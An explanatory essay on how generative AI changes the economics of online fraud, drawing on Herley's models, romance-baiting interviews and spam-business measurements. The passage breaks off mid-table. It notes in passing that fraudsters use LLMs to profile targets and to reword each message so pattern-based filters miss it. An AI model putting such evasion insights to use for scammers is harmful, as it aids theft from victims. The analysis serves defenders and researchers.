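# Does generative AI shift the cost balance between fraudsters and defenders?

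## What fraud costs the two sides

Online fraud uses deception by email, text message, phone or social media to take a victim's money. Its most familiar form is phishing, in which a fraudster sends a message posing as someone trustworthy to get a click, a password or money. Other forms include romance scams, fake job offers and false instructions to a company's payment staff. Generative AI is software that produces new material on request. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, fraudsters have had cheap access to one kind, large language models (LLMs), which write and converse in text. Other kinds imitate faces and voices. Writing a fluent, personal message used to take time and a good command of the victim's language, and now takes neither. Whether this shifts the cost balance between fraudsters and the banks, email providers and ordinary users who defend against them depends on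 which part of a fraud was expensive before generative AI. People have given two answers to that question.

In April 2023, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan argued in Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Phishing* that labour had limited fraud and that AI removes the labour. Plenty of people reply to scam emails, they argued, but fraudsters lack the time to talk each of them into paying. With a chatbot doing the talking, one person with a laptop could run hundreds or thousands of scams at once. The organisation CivAI takes a similar view in *AI is Changing the Economics of Cybercrime*, and adds that AI also raises the yield of each attack, for example through malware that searches a laptop flexibly for exploitable information. In a 2026 podcast episode, Complex Systems' *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar*, the software engineer Goregaokar and the host, Patrick McKenzie,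 extend the argument to elaborate cons, such as a fake company that interviews a programmer and steals an email login when the programmer signs a confidentiality agreement. Such cons were always possible but cost too much to run on most people. McKenzie expected that within six to twelve months anyone able to buy a $500 gift card would be worth targeting this way.

The opposing answer is that writing was never the costly part. The classic statement of this view is *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011), which argued that criminals steal far more bank passwords than they can use because cashing out is so hard. Cashing out means turning a victim's payment or stolen data into money the fraudster can safely spend. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground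 forums and chat channels, and names the "boring" work of administration, cashing out and customer management as a key barrier to growth. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026), summarizing earlier measurements, similarly reports that accounts, traffic and infrastructure are cheap and easy to multiply, while channels for collecting money are scarce, subject to identity checks and slow to grow. The two camps overlap, since McKenzie also thinks that difficulty moving money constrains scammers, and Hughes and colleagues allow that AI tools may take over some of the boring work.

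### One scam, step by step

In romance baiting, a stranger befriends the victim online, builds an attachment over weeks or months, then steers the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed five victims and 145 insiders from such operations. Most of the insiders were low-level workers who had survived trafficking.

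Operators start by contacting strangers in bulk to find targets. They use the first few conversations to learn a person's age, job, family, daily schedule and investment experience, and drop anyone who is poor, sceptical or slow to reply. Generative AI can do some of this research in advance. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated tool for spear phishing, in which each message is tailored to its recipient, produced accurate profiles of the targets in 88% of cases.

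Writing messages already took little work, since workers copied from scripts. LLMs help with language and tone. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 34 insiders from late 2024 onwards, and all of them reported using ChatGPT daily. Its routine uses were polishing drafts, translating, and drafting replies from the chat history.

Delivery costs little with or without AI. The operators paid $70 to $100 for the identity documents behind a social media profile. Asia Times reports that some ready-made phishing kits for text-message scams probably sold for under $500, and that one campaign sent 330,000 texts in a day. AI can still make a message more likely to arrive. Hughes and colleagues point out that many defences look for repeated patterns, and an LLM lets the sender word every message differently.

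Most staff in fraud operations talk to targets, including 87% of a Myanmar division of about 300 people that Gressel and colleagues mapped. An LLM replaces the most hours in this work, but insiders said that trafficked workers still cost less than paid access to a model.

Senior staff take over at the payment step. Insiders consistently said that syndicates keep this step for their best people, because a mistake wastes weeks of preparation. The staff bring the victim onto a counterfeit investment site, show early gains and often allow a small real withdrawal, then press for larger deposits and invent fees when the victim tries to leave. One worker had heard that a copy of such a site, including source code, cost a little over $200, so AI can save little on building one.

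Cash-out is the last step of a fraud, and generative AI helps least with it. Florêncio and Herley use a thought experiment to explain why cashing out from US bank accounts is difficult. US rules require a bank to refund a consumer whose account a thief has emptied. If a password alone were enough to send money irreversibly and without trace, any customer could steal from her own account and claim the refund. Banks therefore have to keep password-only transfers reversible, and a thief needs another person, a money mule, to turn a reversible transfer into an irreversible one. In their worked example, the thief sends $9,000 from the victim's account to the mule, who keeps $900 as commission and wires $8,100 abroad. When the fraud is discovered, the bank refunds the victim and takes the $9,000 back from the mule, who ends up losing the $8,100 that the thief gains.

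Florêncio and Herley confined the argument to stolen passwords and American consumers, and it applies only partly to romance baiting. Romance-baiting victims send the money willingly, often in cryptocurrency, which no bank can reverse. Laundering has also become a service for hire. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026), the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis counted more than $82 billion of laundered cryptocurrency in 2025, of which Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion. These networks advertise on platforms with escrow and customer ratings, and some services passed $1 billion within 236 days of starting, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Money Launderers Drive Global Ecosystem Worth $82bn*. Such rapid growth is hard to reconcile with the view that cash-out is always slow to expand. However, it came from new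 payment channels and a new class of middlemen, not from better scam text.

### The fraudster's profit per target

These steps combine into one sum. The fraudster's expected profit from a target is the probability of delivery, times the probability of a response, times the probability that a person who responds pays, times the amount the fraudster keeps, minus the costs of each step:

profit per target = *d* × *r* × *p* × *K* − *a* − *d* × *r* × *h*

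Here *d*, *r* and *p* are the three probabilities. *K* is the amount the fraudster keeps after launderers have taken their commission and banks have frozen or reversed what they can, so the cost of cash-out is already deducted. The cost *a* covers finding the target, writing and delivery, and the fraudster pays it for every target. The cost *h* covers the work on one person who responds, from the first reply to the payment. Rearranging gives a profit of *d* × *r* × (*p* × *K* − *h*) − *a*, so a reply is worth pursuing only if *p* × *K*, the average takings from a person who responds, exceeds *h*.

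An invented example illustrates the disagreement. Suppose half of all messages arrive, 1% of the people who receive one respond, 2% of those pay, the fraudster keeps $2,000 from each (*K*), and *a* is two cents. Each person who responds then brings in $40 on average. If working on that person costs $38 (*h*), the scam loses one cent per target. An LLM that cuts *h* by nine tenths turns that loss into a profit of 16 cents. If *h* were only $4, the scam would already earn 16 cents per target, and the same cut would add less than two. In that case, a bank that halved *K* would have a much larger effect, reducing the profit from 16 cents to six. Schneier and Raghavan have scams with a large *h* in mind. Florêncio and Herley studied password theft, where *h* is small because the theft involves almost no conversation with the account holder.

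Profit per target also leaves out how many targets a gang can handle. Every fraud has a bottleneck, the scarcest or most expensive step, which limits how much fraud takes place. Florêncio and Herley cite researchers who recovered 8,310 bank passwords in ten days from a single network of infected computers, or about 303,000 a year. Most mules last for one transfer, so using every password would take roughly a third of a million mules a year. They also noticed that sellers on underground markets asked at most about 5% of an account's balance for its password, which leaves about 95% of the value to whoever can empty the account. The 5% is an asking price, and they say nobody had published an observation of a completed sale, but the gap is so large that it would remain even if the estimate were well off. While mules are the bottleneck, cheaper phishing mostly adds to a stock of passwords that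 nobody can use.

### What defenders pay

Defenders filter the emails that fraudsters send. In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor observe that a phishing email is an ordinary email, and the harm is in the linked page or the attachment. They regard email scanners and lists of known bad addresses as the best defence, whether a person or an LLM wrote the text.

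Filters also produce false positives by blocking or flagging legitimate messages or payments, and somebody has to investigate each alert to find out whether it is real. *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise* (Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical regional bank with 800 alerts a day, about 90% of them false, that each take 15 minutes to investigate. Staff spend 200 hours a day on these alerts, including 180 on false ones, so the bank uses two and a half hours of staff time for every real fraud. In the same example, an AI assistant halves the number of alerts that need a person and cuts the time for each to nine minutes, which reduces the total to about 60 hours. Generative AI can thus lower the defender's costs too, though the example is based on industry figures rather than measurements from an actual bank.

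The number of investigators also limits how many alerts defenders can review. In *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud on Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system, a limited number of analysts work through a queue of alerts, and a payment goes through if nobody reviews it within the legal holding period. The simulator's settings come from official figures. Customers contest 0.030% of payments and banks uphold claims on 0.0056% of payments, so staff handle more than five claims for each one they uphold.

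Fraud controls take up honest users' time. Jagtiani and colleagues recommend that banks slow down risky payments, which also delays legitimate payments that look risky. When McKenzie asked Goregaokar why banks do not block transfers to anyone the customer has never paid before, Goregaokar replied that he pays new people all the time.

Reimbursement moves a loss from one party to another without adding to the total harm. In the United States a consumer bears at most $50 of an unauthorised electronic transfer, and most banks waive even that. The bank absorbs the rest, recovers it from a money mule or a merchant, or passes it on in fees. Who ends up bearing the loss determines who has a reason to prevent the next fraud.

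Lost trust is the hardest cost to measure in dollars. Goregaokar describes a call from the Los Angeles police in which the officer gave an email address at lapd.online, a domain with no working website. He phoned the front desk and learned that the call was genuine. As imitation gets better, people need to make more checks like this before they will deal with genuine institutions.

### Three meanings of "cost balance"

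People who say that AI shifts the cost balance may mean different things. They may be comparing what it costs a fraudster to attempt one fraud by sending a message with what it costs a defender to screen that message. They may be comparing the fraudster's cost of finding one more victim who pays with the defender's cost of preventing one more loss. Or they may mean the total harm that fraud does for each dollar the fraudster earns, called the externality ratio, which economists have applied to email spam.

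In the invented example below, AI cuts the cost of a message to a tenth. Over the same period, banks begin to hold suspicious payments for review, so that far fewer messages end in a loss.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudster's cost per message | 10 cents | 1 cent |
| Defender's cost per message | 1 cent | 0.8 cents |
| Messages sent | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Messages needed for one fraud | 1,000 | 20,000 |
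| Fraudster's cost of one more fraud | $100 | $200 |
| Defender's cost of preventing one more fraud | $300 | $150 |
| Victims' losses, at $1,000 each | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| Cost of defence, including users' time | $50,000 | $60,000 |
| Amount fraudsters keep, at $600 per fraud | $60,000 | $12,000 |
| Total harm per dollar kept | $2.50 | $6.67 |

The cost balance per message has shifted towards the fraudster, who used to pay ten times as much as the defender and now pays barely more. For each additional fraud, however, it has shifted towards the defender, because finding a victim now costs the fraudster twice as much and preventing a loss costs half as much. Total harm has fallen from $150,000 to $80,000. Harm per dollar earned by the fraudsters has more than doubled, but only because their income fell faster than the harm did. They keep sending messages because each one still brings in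 three cents and costs one.

### What each kind of evidence can measure

Most evidence about AI and fraud bears on one or two terms of the profit formula. An economic model shows whether fraud rises or falls when a term changes, but its estimate of how much is only as good as its inputs. Studies of spam and of CAPTCHAs (online tests meant to be easy for people and hard for machines) have measured whole businesses from first contact to income, but those businesses predate LLMs. Field experiments with AI-written phishing measure *r*, usually as the click rate, the share of recipients who follow a link. Researchers cannot let their subjects lose money, so *p* and *K* remain unknown. Tests of AI in conversation come closer to measuring *p* by using a stand-in for payment. Gressel and colleagues, for example, had an LLM chat with volunteers for a week and then ask them to install a harmless app.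 Trials of filters and of AI-assisted review bear on *d* and on the defender's costs, but their weakness is that the fraudsters in a test set do not adapt.

Researchers who watch criminals directly see more of the fraud chain, but they mostly see discussions. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) searched nine fraud-related communities on Dread, a darknet forum, for terms related to generative AI. The terms appeared in 1.04% of posts and comments in the hacking community and 0.04% of those in the laundering community. This difference could mean that AI does little to help fraudsters cash out, or that launderers discuss their tools somewhere more private.

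Loss statistics reflect every factor in the cost balance, but only for fraud that victims report. They also change with payment rules, the number of fraudsters and the state of the economy, so nobody can tell from the total how much of the loss is due to AI.

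## What economic models predict when messages become cheap

Most of the theory applied to AI-written fraud is older than LLMs. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research wrote or co-wrote much of it between 2008 and 2016 to explain why online crime did less damage than security experts expected. His models treat fraudsters as businesses that drop a scam when it stops being profitable. The effect of cheaper messages depends on which cost falls and how many other fraudsters get the same saving.

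### How much free writing can save

Let *T* be the fraudster's cost per success, that is, all the costs divided by the number of victims who pay. Let *s* be the share of *T* that goes on writing. If an LLM makes writing *k* times cheaper and nothing else changes, the cost per success becomes

*T* × (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

As *k* grows, the last term approaches zero and the cost approaches (1 − *s*) × *T*. Even if writing messages were free, the total cost would therefore fall by at most a fraction *s*, and a fixed budget would pay for at most 1/(1 − *s*) times as many frauds as before. That gain is small unless *s* is large. Computer engineers know the same result as Amdahl's law, which limits how much faster a program can run when only part of it speeds up.

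| Share of the cost that becomes free | Frauds the same budget can pay for |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 times as many |
| 50% | 2 times as many |
| 80% | 5 times as many |
| 95% | 20 times as many |

In generic phishing, the fraudster sends one message to many people, so *s* was close to zero before AI and eliminating the writing cost saves almost nothing. Spear phishing needs a new message for each person, so the saving is larger. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the cost of generating a tailored email at $0.002 to $0.004.

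Conversation is the main cost of romance baiting. In the Myanmar division that Gressel and colleagues mapped, 87% of staff talk to targets. If those staff also accounted for 87% of the division's costs, free conversation would let the same budget pay for nearly eight times as many frauds. Their true share is probably lower, because trafficked workers cost little and the operation also pays for premises, accounts and senior staff.

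The calculation assumes the messages work as well as before. If AI-written text draws more replies, the cost per success can fall by more than *s*. Each additional message can also be less effective. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* lists diminishing returns among the forces that limit an attacker's gains, using the example of someone who sends more spear-phishing emails to one organisation with AI.

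The calculation also assumes that the fraudster can buy more of everything else at the old price. If the supply of money mules already limits the number of frauds, free writing and conversation won't increase it. When many gangs compete for the same mules, the mules can demand a higher commission, and part of the saving on writing goes to them.

### Which replies are worth pursuing

Cheaper conversation also changes whom a fraudster tries to cheat. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) starts from a puzzle about emails that promise a share of a West African fortune. On a website that collects such emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named a different West African country. Nigeria is so closely associated with this scam that naming almost any other country would seem likely to get more replies.

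Herley argues that a fraudster does not want as many replies as possible because, although sending the email costs almost nothing, every reply starts a long exchange that the fraudster has to pay for. An absurd story puts off most of the false positives, people who would reply and then realise that it is a scam, and leaves the few who are likely to pay.

The model behind this answer has a population of *N* people, of whom a fraction *d* are "viable", meaning that they would pay if the fraudster worked on them. (Here *d* is the density of victims, not the probability of delivery.) *G* is the net gain from working on a viable person, and *C* is the cost of working on someone who never pays. The fraudster works on a fraction *t* of the viable people, the true positive rate, and a fraction *f* of the others, the false positive rate. The expected profit is

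*E* = *N* × [*d* × *t* × *G* − (1 − *d*) × *f* × *C*]

The fraudster cannot see who is viable and has to judge by signs such as a reply to a particular email. A looser standard raises both *t* and *f*. Plotting *t* against *f* gives a curve that is steep at first, while the fraudster pursues only the best prospects, and flattens as the remaining prospects get worse.

Suppose the fraudster loosens the standard slightly, so that *t* rises by Δ*t* and *f* by Δ*f*. This adds *N* × *d* × *G* × Δ*t* in gains and *N* × (1 − *d*) × *C* × Δ*f* in costs. Loosening pays until the two are equal, which happens where the slope of the curve is

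Δ*t*/Δ*f* = ((1 − *d*)/*d*) × (*C*/*G*)

A high slope means the fraudster applies a strict standard when choosing targets. If one person in 10,000 is viable, each viable person yields $2,000, and a wasted conversation costs $20, the slope is 9,999 × 0.01, or about 100. If an LLM lowers that cost to $0.20, the slope falls to about 1. Herley's example curve describes a fraudster who, given one viable and one non-viable person, ranks the viable one higher 90% of the time. For a population of one million, that curve gives the following results.

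| | $20 per conversation | $0.20 per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Viable people pursued (*t*) | 5.18% | 81.8% |
| Other people pursued (*f*) | 0.029% | 18.2% |
| Conversations | about 295 | about 182,000 |
| Victims who pay | about 5 | about 82 |
| Spent on people who never pay | $5,800 | $36,400 |
| Profit | $4,600 | $127,200 |

At $20 per conversation, the pitch has to be so implausible that only about three in 10,000 of the people who would never pay reply. At $0.20, it can be believable enough that nearly one in five of them do. Most of the gain comes from this change of pitch. A fraudster with 20-cent conversations who kept the implausible email would still find only five victims and earn about $10,300.

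Cheaper messages also waste far more people's time. For every victim, more than 2,000 other people hold a conversation that does not end in fraud, up from about 56.

No scam email draws replies from 18% of its recipients, so a real fraudster whose conversations cost $0.20 each would run out of replies long before reaching this optimum. The fraudster should answer every reply and write whichever pitch draws the most. Some selection still increases profit, though, because conversations with all one million people at that cost would bring in a total profit of about $20.

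Herley thought real fraudsters would be more selective than the formula suggests, because they can run out of money. In one example, an attempt costs $20 and one in 1,000 succeeds. A fraudster who starts with $10,000 can afford 500 attempts and has about a 60% chance of going broke before finding a victim. At $0.20 per attempt, the same money buys 50,000 attempts and the risk practically disappears. Cheap attempts also help with what Herley called a Catch-22, in which fraudsters can learn to recognise rare victims only after finding many of them.

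### Do replies reveal who will pay?

In a 2023 essay in Schneier on Security, Schneier and Raghavan accept Herley's explanation of the absurd email but argue that LLMs make it obsolete. They add that far more people would fall for a subtle, flexible scammer than for one posing as the king of Nigeria. Goregaokar similarly argues on Complex Systems that people who feel safe because they would never fall for the Nigerian prince may be mistaken.

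In Herley's terms, these authors expect *d* to rise, which would matter even more than a fall in *C*. If one person in 1,000 were viable instead of one in 10,000, a fraudster still paying $20 per conversation would find about 360 victims per million people instead of five. Neither source measures how much larger the pool of victims is.

The model works only if a reply to an absurd email is a reliable sign that the person may pay. flyingpenguin's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* disputes Herley's picture of gullible victims. It cites an analysis of the emails' language by a researcher named Ottenheimer, who said the victims were mainly well-educated Westerners such as professors, doctors and bankers. This weakens Herley's description of the victims more than his formula, which requires only that people who answer such emails pay more often than people who do not. Herley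 did not test that requirement; he counted how many emails named Nigeria but did not compare the profits from two different pitches.

Scambaiters pose as victims and send dishonest signals to waste a scammer's time. Herley proposed adding such false positives deliberately, because profits fall steeply as victims become rarer. This tactic depends on the scammer's time being expensive. In the example above, if each conversation costs $20, about 230 scambaiters among the people who reply would eliminate the profit. If each costs $0.20 and the scammer uses the pitch that suits that cost, it would take about 640,000.

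*The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to conversations in which both the scammer and the scambaiter may be AI agents. Conversations in the model last up to 25 turns, and after each turn the scammer updates an estimate of the chance that the other party is a real victim, then presses on, probes or gives up. The scammer loses 5 points for each turn spent on a scambaiter and gains 100 for a payment.

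Scammers earned an average of 28 points per conversation when 30% of targets were scambaiters, and lost points on average once that share passed 55% to 60%. At most scambaiter shares, scammers who reached a real victim still extracted a payment about half the time, so scambaiters protected real victims mainly by making scamming less profitable.

The threshold depends on those point values. Ten turns with a scambaiter use up half the points that a payment brings in, whereas a $0.20 conversation costs a ten-thousandth of the $2,000 gain in the example above. With costs that low, scambaiters would instead have to hurt the scammer by getting them to reveal the mule account meant to receive the money. Satyam and colleagues give each simulated campaign 50 such accounts and retire one each time a scambaiter captures its details.

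### Attacks that used to cost too much

Many frauds are technically possible but rare because they require work on each target. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) distinguishes scalable attacks, whose cost hardly depends on the number of targets, from targeted attacks, which take effort for each person. Scalable attacks reach vastly more people, so targeted ones are profitable only when the attacker can pick out unusually valuable victims. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) states the general rule that an attack on the public must either be scalable or include an efficient way to find the right targets.

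*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by Florêncio and Herley, argues that a mass attacker has to make money on average across everyone attacked. Some people use their dog's name as a password, and learning that name may occasionally open a bank account, but learning the names of a million users' dogs costs far more than the information is worth. They conclude that many careless people escape harm because there are too few of them to cover the cost of finding them.

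LLMs weaken this protection by making the search cheaper. Suppose finding one dog's name costs $2, one name in 10,000 opens an account, and each account yields $2,000. Searching for a million names then costs $2 million and brings in $200,000. If an LLM can find each name for two cents, the search costs $20,000. The thief then makes a profit of $180,000, provided all 100 accounts can be cashed out.

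*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) makes a similar case for hacking, including blackmail tailored to each victim. In May 2025, the paper judged that the attacks it demonstrated were probably still too expensive to be profitable, but that this would not last because the price of a given level of LLM performance had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 over three years.

### What free entry does to earnings

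All these calculations describe one fraudster, but competitors can use any publicly available tool too. *A Profitless Endeavor* (Herley and Florêncio, 2008) compares phishing to an open fishing ground, where nobody owns the fish and each boat reduces what is left for the others. The pool of money that phishers can reach is limited. Each theft leaves less for other phishers and makes the victim more careful with the rest. As total effort grows, the total amount stolen rises to a peak and then falls.

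A single gang controlling all phishing would never push effort past the point where total revenue peaks, but independent phishers have no reason to stop there. Newcomers keep arriving as long as an hour of phishing brings in more than it costs, and for most phishers the main cost is what they could have earned doing something else. Entry stops when revenue and cost are equal, so the average phisher earns no more than in another available job.

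To see the effect on total losses, suppose that phishers take an average of $100 an hour when hardly anyone phishes, and that this average falls by one dollar for every thousand hours they work in total each month. With free entry, phishers keep adding hours until average takings equal the cost of an hour.

| Cost of an hour's phishing | Hours worked per month | Total stolen per month |
|---|---|---|
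| $80 | 20,000 | $1.6 million |
| $60 | 40,000 | $2.4 million |
| $40 | 60,000 | $2.4 million |
| $20 | 80,000 | $1.6 million |

When the cost falls from $40 to $20, phishers work a third more hours and steal a third less. Herley and Florêncio believed that phishing was in this position, so they concluded that easier phishing lowers total losses and that growing volumes of phishing email indicate poor returns. When the cost falls from $80 to $60, however, the amount stolen rises by half. They ruled this case out for phishing because the survey firm Gartner had estimated that 66% of the population had already received phishing emails, which they took to mean that no large untouched group remained.

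That argument is reasonable for generic phishing, which one phisher started with $60 of software, but it does not apply to scams that needed months of skilled conversation. Those scams cost so much to run that fraudsters left most potential victims alone, so they probably belong in the upper half of the table, where a fall in costs increases losses.

The $80 and $20 rows have the same amount stolen, but the $20 row has four times as much phishing, so filtering costs and public distrust would be higher. Herley and Florêncio thought the loss of trust in email and online commerce mattered more than the stolen money.

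Heiding and colleagues estimate that AI tools could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable when the attacker targets groups of about 10,000 people, The Debrief reports. In the free-entry model, such a gain lasts only until others copy the method. Herley told Dark Reading, in *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job*, that automation lowers both the barrier to entry and the returns, since "low-skill jobs pay like low-skill jobs".

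Herley and Florêncio cite the English privateers who raided Spanish and French ships from 1625 as an example of how fast competition can remove unusually high profits, which in this case lasted about four years. Newcomers may keep taking up phishing after it stops being profitable because they believe stories of easy money. Experienced phishers can earn more by selling them tools than by phishing.

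Herley and Florêncio also estimated how much phishing took from Americans. Using two measurements, one from a browser toolbar and one from the traffic logs of phishing sites, they put the share of web users who typed a password into a phishing site at 0.37% a year. They assumed that half of these people had their account compromised and that each lost $200, the median in a 2007 Gartner survey. For 165 million users, this gives

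165,000,000 × 0.0037 × 0.5 × $200 ≈ $61 million a year

Their total was about a fiftieth of Gartner's, and they warned that it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. They used the median loss, even though a total depends on the mean, because a few people who exaggerate can distort the mean of a survey. Using Gartner's mean of $886 instead gives about $270 million, still less than a tenth of Gartner's figure. The low total supports their view that phishing paid badly in 2008, but it does not show that losses fell as phishing became easier.

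LLMs cast the most doubt on the assumption that the pool of victims is limited. If AI makes new kinds of people worth deceiving, as Schneier and Raghavan expect, the pool grows and total losses can rise even while competition keeps each fraudster's earnings low. US consumers reported $15.9 billion of fraud losses to the Federal Trade Commission in 2025, up from $12 billion the year before, according to Satyam and colleagues. These figures cover every kind of fraud, so they do not refute a model of password phishing, but they are a reason not to apply that model's prediction of falling losses to fraud as a whole.

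New fraudsters may not be able to enter the market freely either, because a gang that controls a compound of trafficked workers and has access to launderers can keep competitors out. Cheap AI conversation weakens the advantage of controlling workers, but not the advantage of having access to launderers.

### When attackers and defenders both spend more

Herley's models mostly treat defenders' behavior as fixed. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, examine what happens when both sides increase their investment together. In one of their examples, this helps the attacker at first and the defender later. A program has ten undiscovered security flaws. The attacker and the defender each find some at random, and the attacker can use only those the defender has missed. The attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws if each side finds one, 2.5 if each finds five,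 0.9 again if each finds nine, and none if both find all ten.

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce this pattern. A defender who fully covers a point of attack must be able to hold it. With enough investment, the defender must be able to cover every point. At some lower level of investment, the attacker must be able to find a gap. The overall attack must at least partly succeed if it succeeds at any point, and fail if it fails at every point.

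Garfinkel and Dafoe expect missile attacks on a ship to break the second condition, because interceptors get in each other's way when the defender launches too many. If the defender fires one interceptor at each missile and each interceptor succeeds nine times in ten, the ship takes one hit on average from ten missiles and 100 from 1,000. They leave phishing for future work.

Email filtering looks more like missile defence than like the search for flaws. A filter that stops 99% of phishing emails lets through 1,000 out of 100,000 and 10,000 out of a million, even if the defender pays to scan every extra message. The defender cannot close this gap by blocking all doubtful mail, because that would also block legitimate messages. Unlike an interceptor, a filter that recognises one copy of a message can stop all the others, as long as the sender does not use an LLM to reword each one.

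Full coverage is more plausible at the payment step, because stolen money has to pass through a limited number of banks and exchanges. However, a bank that checks every transfer still has to recognise the fraudulent ones. Satyam and colleagues point out that when victims make the payment themselves, the password, device and timing all look normal.

Garfinkel and Dafoe treat everyone who wants to fix a flaw as one defender, but defence against fraud is split between email providers, phone companies, banks and users, who decide separately. Often one of them would pay for a control that saves another money, so their spending may lag behind the attackers'. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies Garfinkel and Dafoe's idea to organisations that are slow to modernise, and warns that AI could ease attackers' shortage of skilled labour and lead to far more attacks.

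*Deception and Detection*, an article in *International Security*, argues that defenders gain more than attackers from automation in cyber conflict, partly because attacks depend on creative deception. That reason is weaker for fraud, where the deception is mostly ordinary conversation. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had LLMs play both seller and buyer in a delivery-fee scam, and each simulated payment cost about 2.5 cents to obtain.

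## The record of email spam

Email spam, or unsolicited advertising sent in bulk, shows what happened the last time sending messages became almost free. By 2008, the going price for sending a million spam emails was under $80. The best measurements of the spam business date from 2008 to 2012 and mostly concern shops selling pills, imitation watches and pirated software. Their customers usually received something for their money, so most of these shops were not frauds in the strict sense. But like fraudsters, they needed their messages to arrive, people to respond and a way to collect payment.

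### What 350 million messages earned

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured the conversion rate of spam by getting inside the Storm botnet, a network of infected computers under one group's remote control. Storm's master servers held message templates and address lists, "worker" computers sent the spam, and "proxy" computers passed instructions between the two. The researchers ran eight proxies and edited the instructions that passed through them, so that links in the spam led to harmless copies of the advertised websites, which the researchers had built. This did not change the amount of spam the workers sent.

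One site imitated a pharmacy that mainly sold drugs such as Viagra. Visitors could fill a shopping cart, but the checkout button led to an error page. The researchers counted everyone who clicked the button as a buyer. The campaign ran for 26 days in March and April 2008.

| Stage | Number | Share of messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347.6 million | 100% |
| Accepted by the recipient's mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 23.8% |
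| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.000008% |

The 28 carts came to $2,731.88, a little under $100 each. Revenue per million messages was therefore

$2,731.88 / 347.6 ≈ $7.86

The market price of sending that many messages was about ten times the revenue from the sales. A spammer who advertised someone else's pharmacy also kept only about half of that revenue, so Kanich and colleagues concluded that hired delivery would be profitable only at a twentieth of its market price.

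Storm kept advertising the pharmacy anyway. The researchers inferred that Storm's owners ran the campaign themselves and paid only for the botnet's upkeep, roughly the wages of two or three good programmers. The pharmacy spam went to nearly the same mix of email domains as the messages that spread Storm to new computers, and only the owners had a reason to send those. The eight proxies handled about 1.5% of the network, which suggests that the whole campaign took in about $7,000 a day and would have taken in $3.5 million a year if it never paused.

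With only 28 sales observed, the true rate could plausibly correspond to anything from 19 to 40 sales, or $5 to $11 per million messages, which is still far below the price of hired delivery. Kanich and colleagues warned against applying their rates to other campaigns, and the rates did differ in two others they followed, which posed as electronic greeting cards and tried to get people to install Storm. About 8% of visitors to those sites ran the program (a harmless substitute), whereas only 0.3% of visitors to the pharmacy tried to buy anything. Clicks are therefore a poor guide to revenue unless one also knows what the site asks visitors to do.

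### What the pharmacies spent

By this time most spammers worked on commission for affiliate programs, which ran the online shops, took the payments and shipped the goods. In the early 2010s, a feud between the owners of rival Russian programs led to hacking on both sides and the release of their internal records. In *PharmaLeaks*, McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues analysed records of more than $185 million in sales by three programs. They had bought from all three for earlier research and found every one of their orders in the leaked data.

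One program, RX-Promotion, also left monthly balance sheets for March to September 2010, when it took in $7.8 million.

| Item | Share of revenue |
|---|---|
| Commissions to spammers and other advertisers | 38.1% |
| Goods and shipping | 17.6% |
| Payment processing | 13.2% |
| Other direct costs | 1.9% |
| Indirect costs (staff, fines, domains, servers, marketing) | 12.8% |
| Profit | 16.3% |

The accounts have no line for writing. Spammers paid any writing costs out of their commission, along with the cost of botnets and address lists, and the amount cannot have been much. One template served a whole campaign, and software varied the subject lines and other details. If the researchers saw 1.5% of Storm's pharmacy spam, the full campaign ran to about 23 billion messages. Paying a copywriter $500 would have added about two cents to the cost of each million messages.

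Better writing could still have attracted more buyers, though how many more can't be estimated from the accounts. However, three quarters of Storm's pharmacy messages never got past the receiving mail server, so a better sales pitch could not have helped them.

### Three banks

Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, in *Click Trajectories* (2011), looked for the bottleneck in this business. Between August and October 2010 they collected nearly a billion links from spam, visited the sites behind them and traced the shops to 45 affiliate programs and store brands. They then attempted 120 purchases, of which 76 passed card authorisation and 56 went through to payment. Of those 56 orders, 49 arrived. The researchers worked with the company that issued their cards, so they could see which bank received each payment.

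Three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, handled payments for more than 95% of the goods, weighted by the amount of spam advertising them. This figure assumes that all the shops in a program used the same bank, as they did in nearly every purchase. Domain registration was also concentrated, with a single Russian company registering almost 40% of the advertised domains. But a spammer could replace a domain within minutes for about a dollar, while getting a new account for accepting cards took days or weeks, and few banks wanted such customers.

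Card networks and brand owners soon began to act on this weakness. In June 2011 Visa classed online pharmacies as high-risk and raised its fines. Brand owners bought goods from the shops, and the card networks used the payment records to identify the seller's bank and demand that it act. For *Priceless* (2012), McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues followed 40 programs over two years by attempting 676 orders. Brand owners and financial firms told them when particular accounts had drawn complaints. All but a handful of those accounts disappeared within 30 days of the complaint.

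The researchers then checked where each program took its next payment after one of its accounts fell out of use.

| | Accounts | Same bank | New bank | No further successful order |
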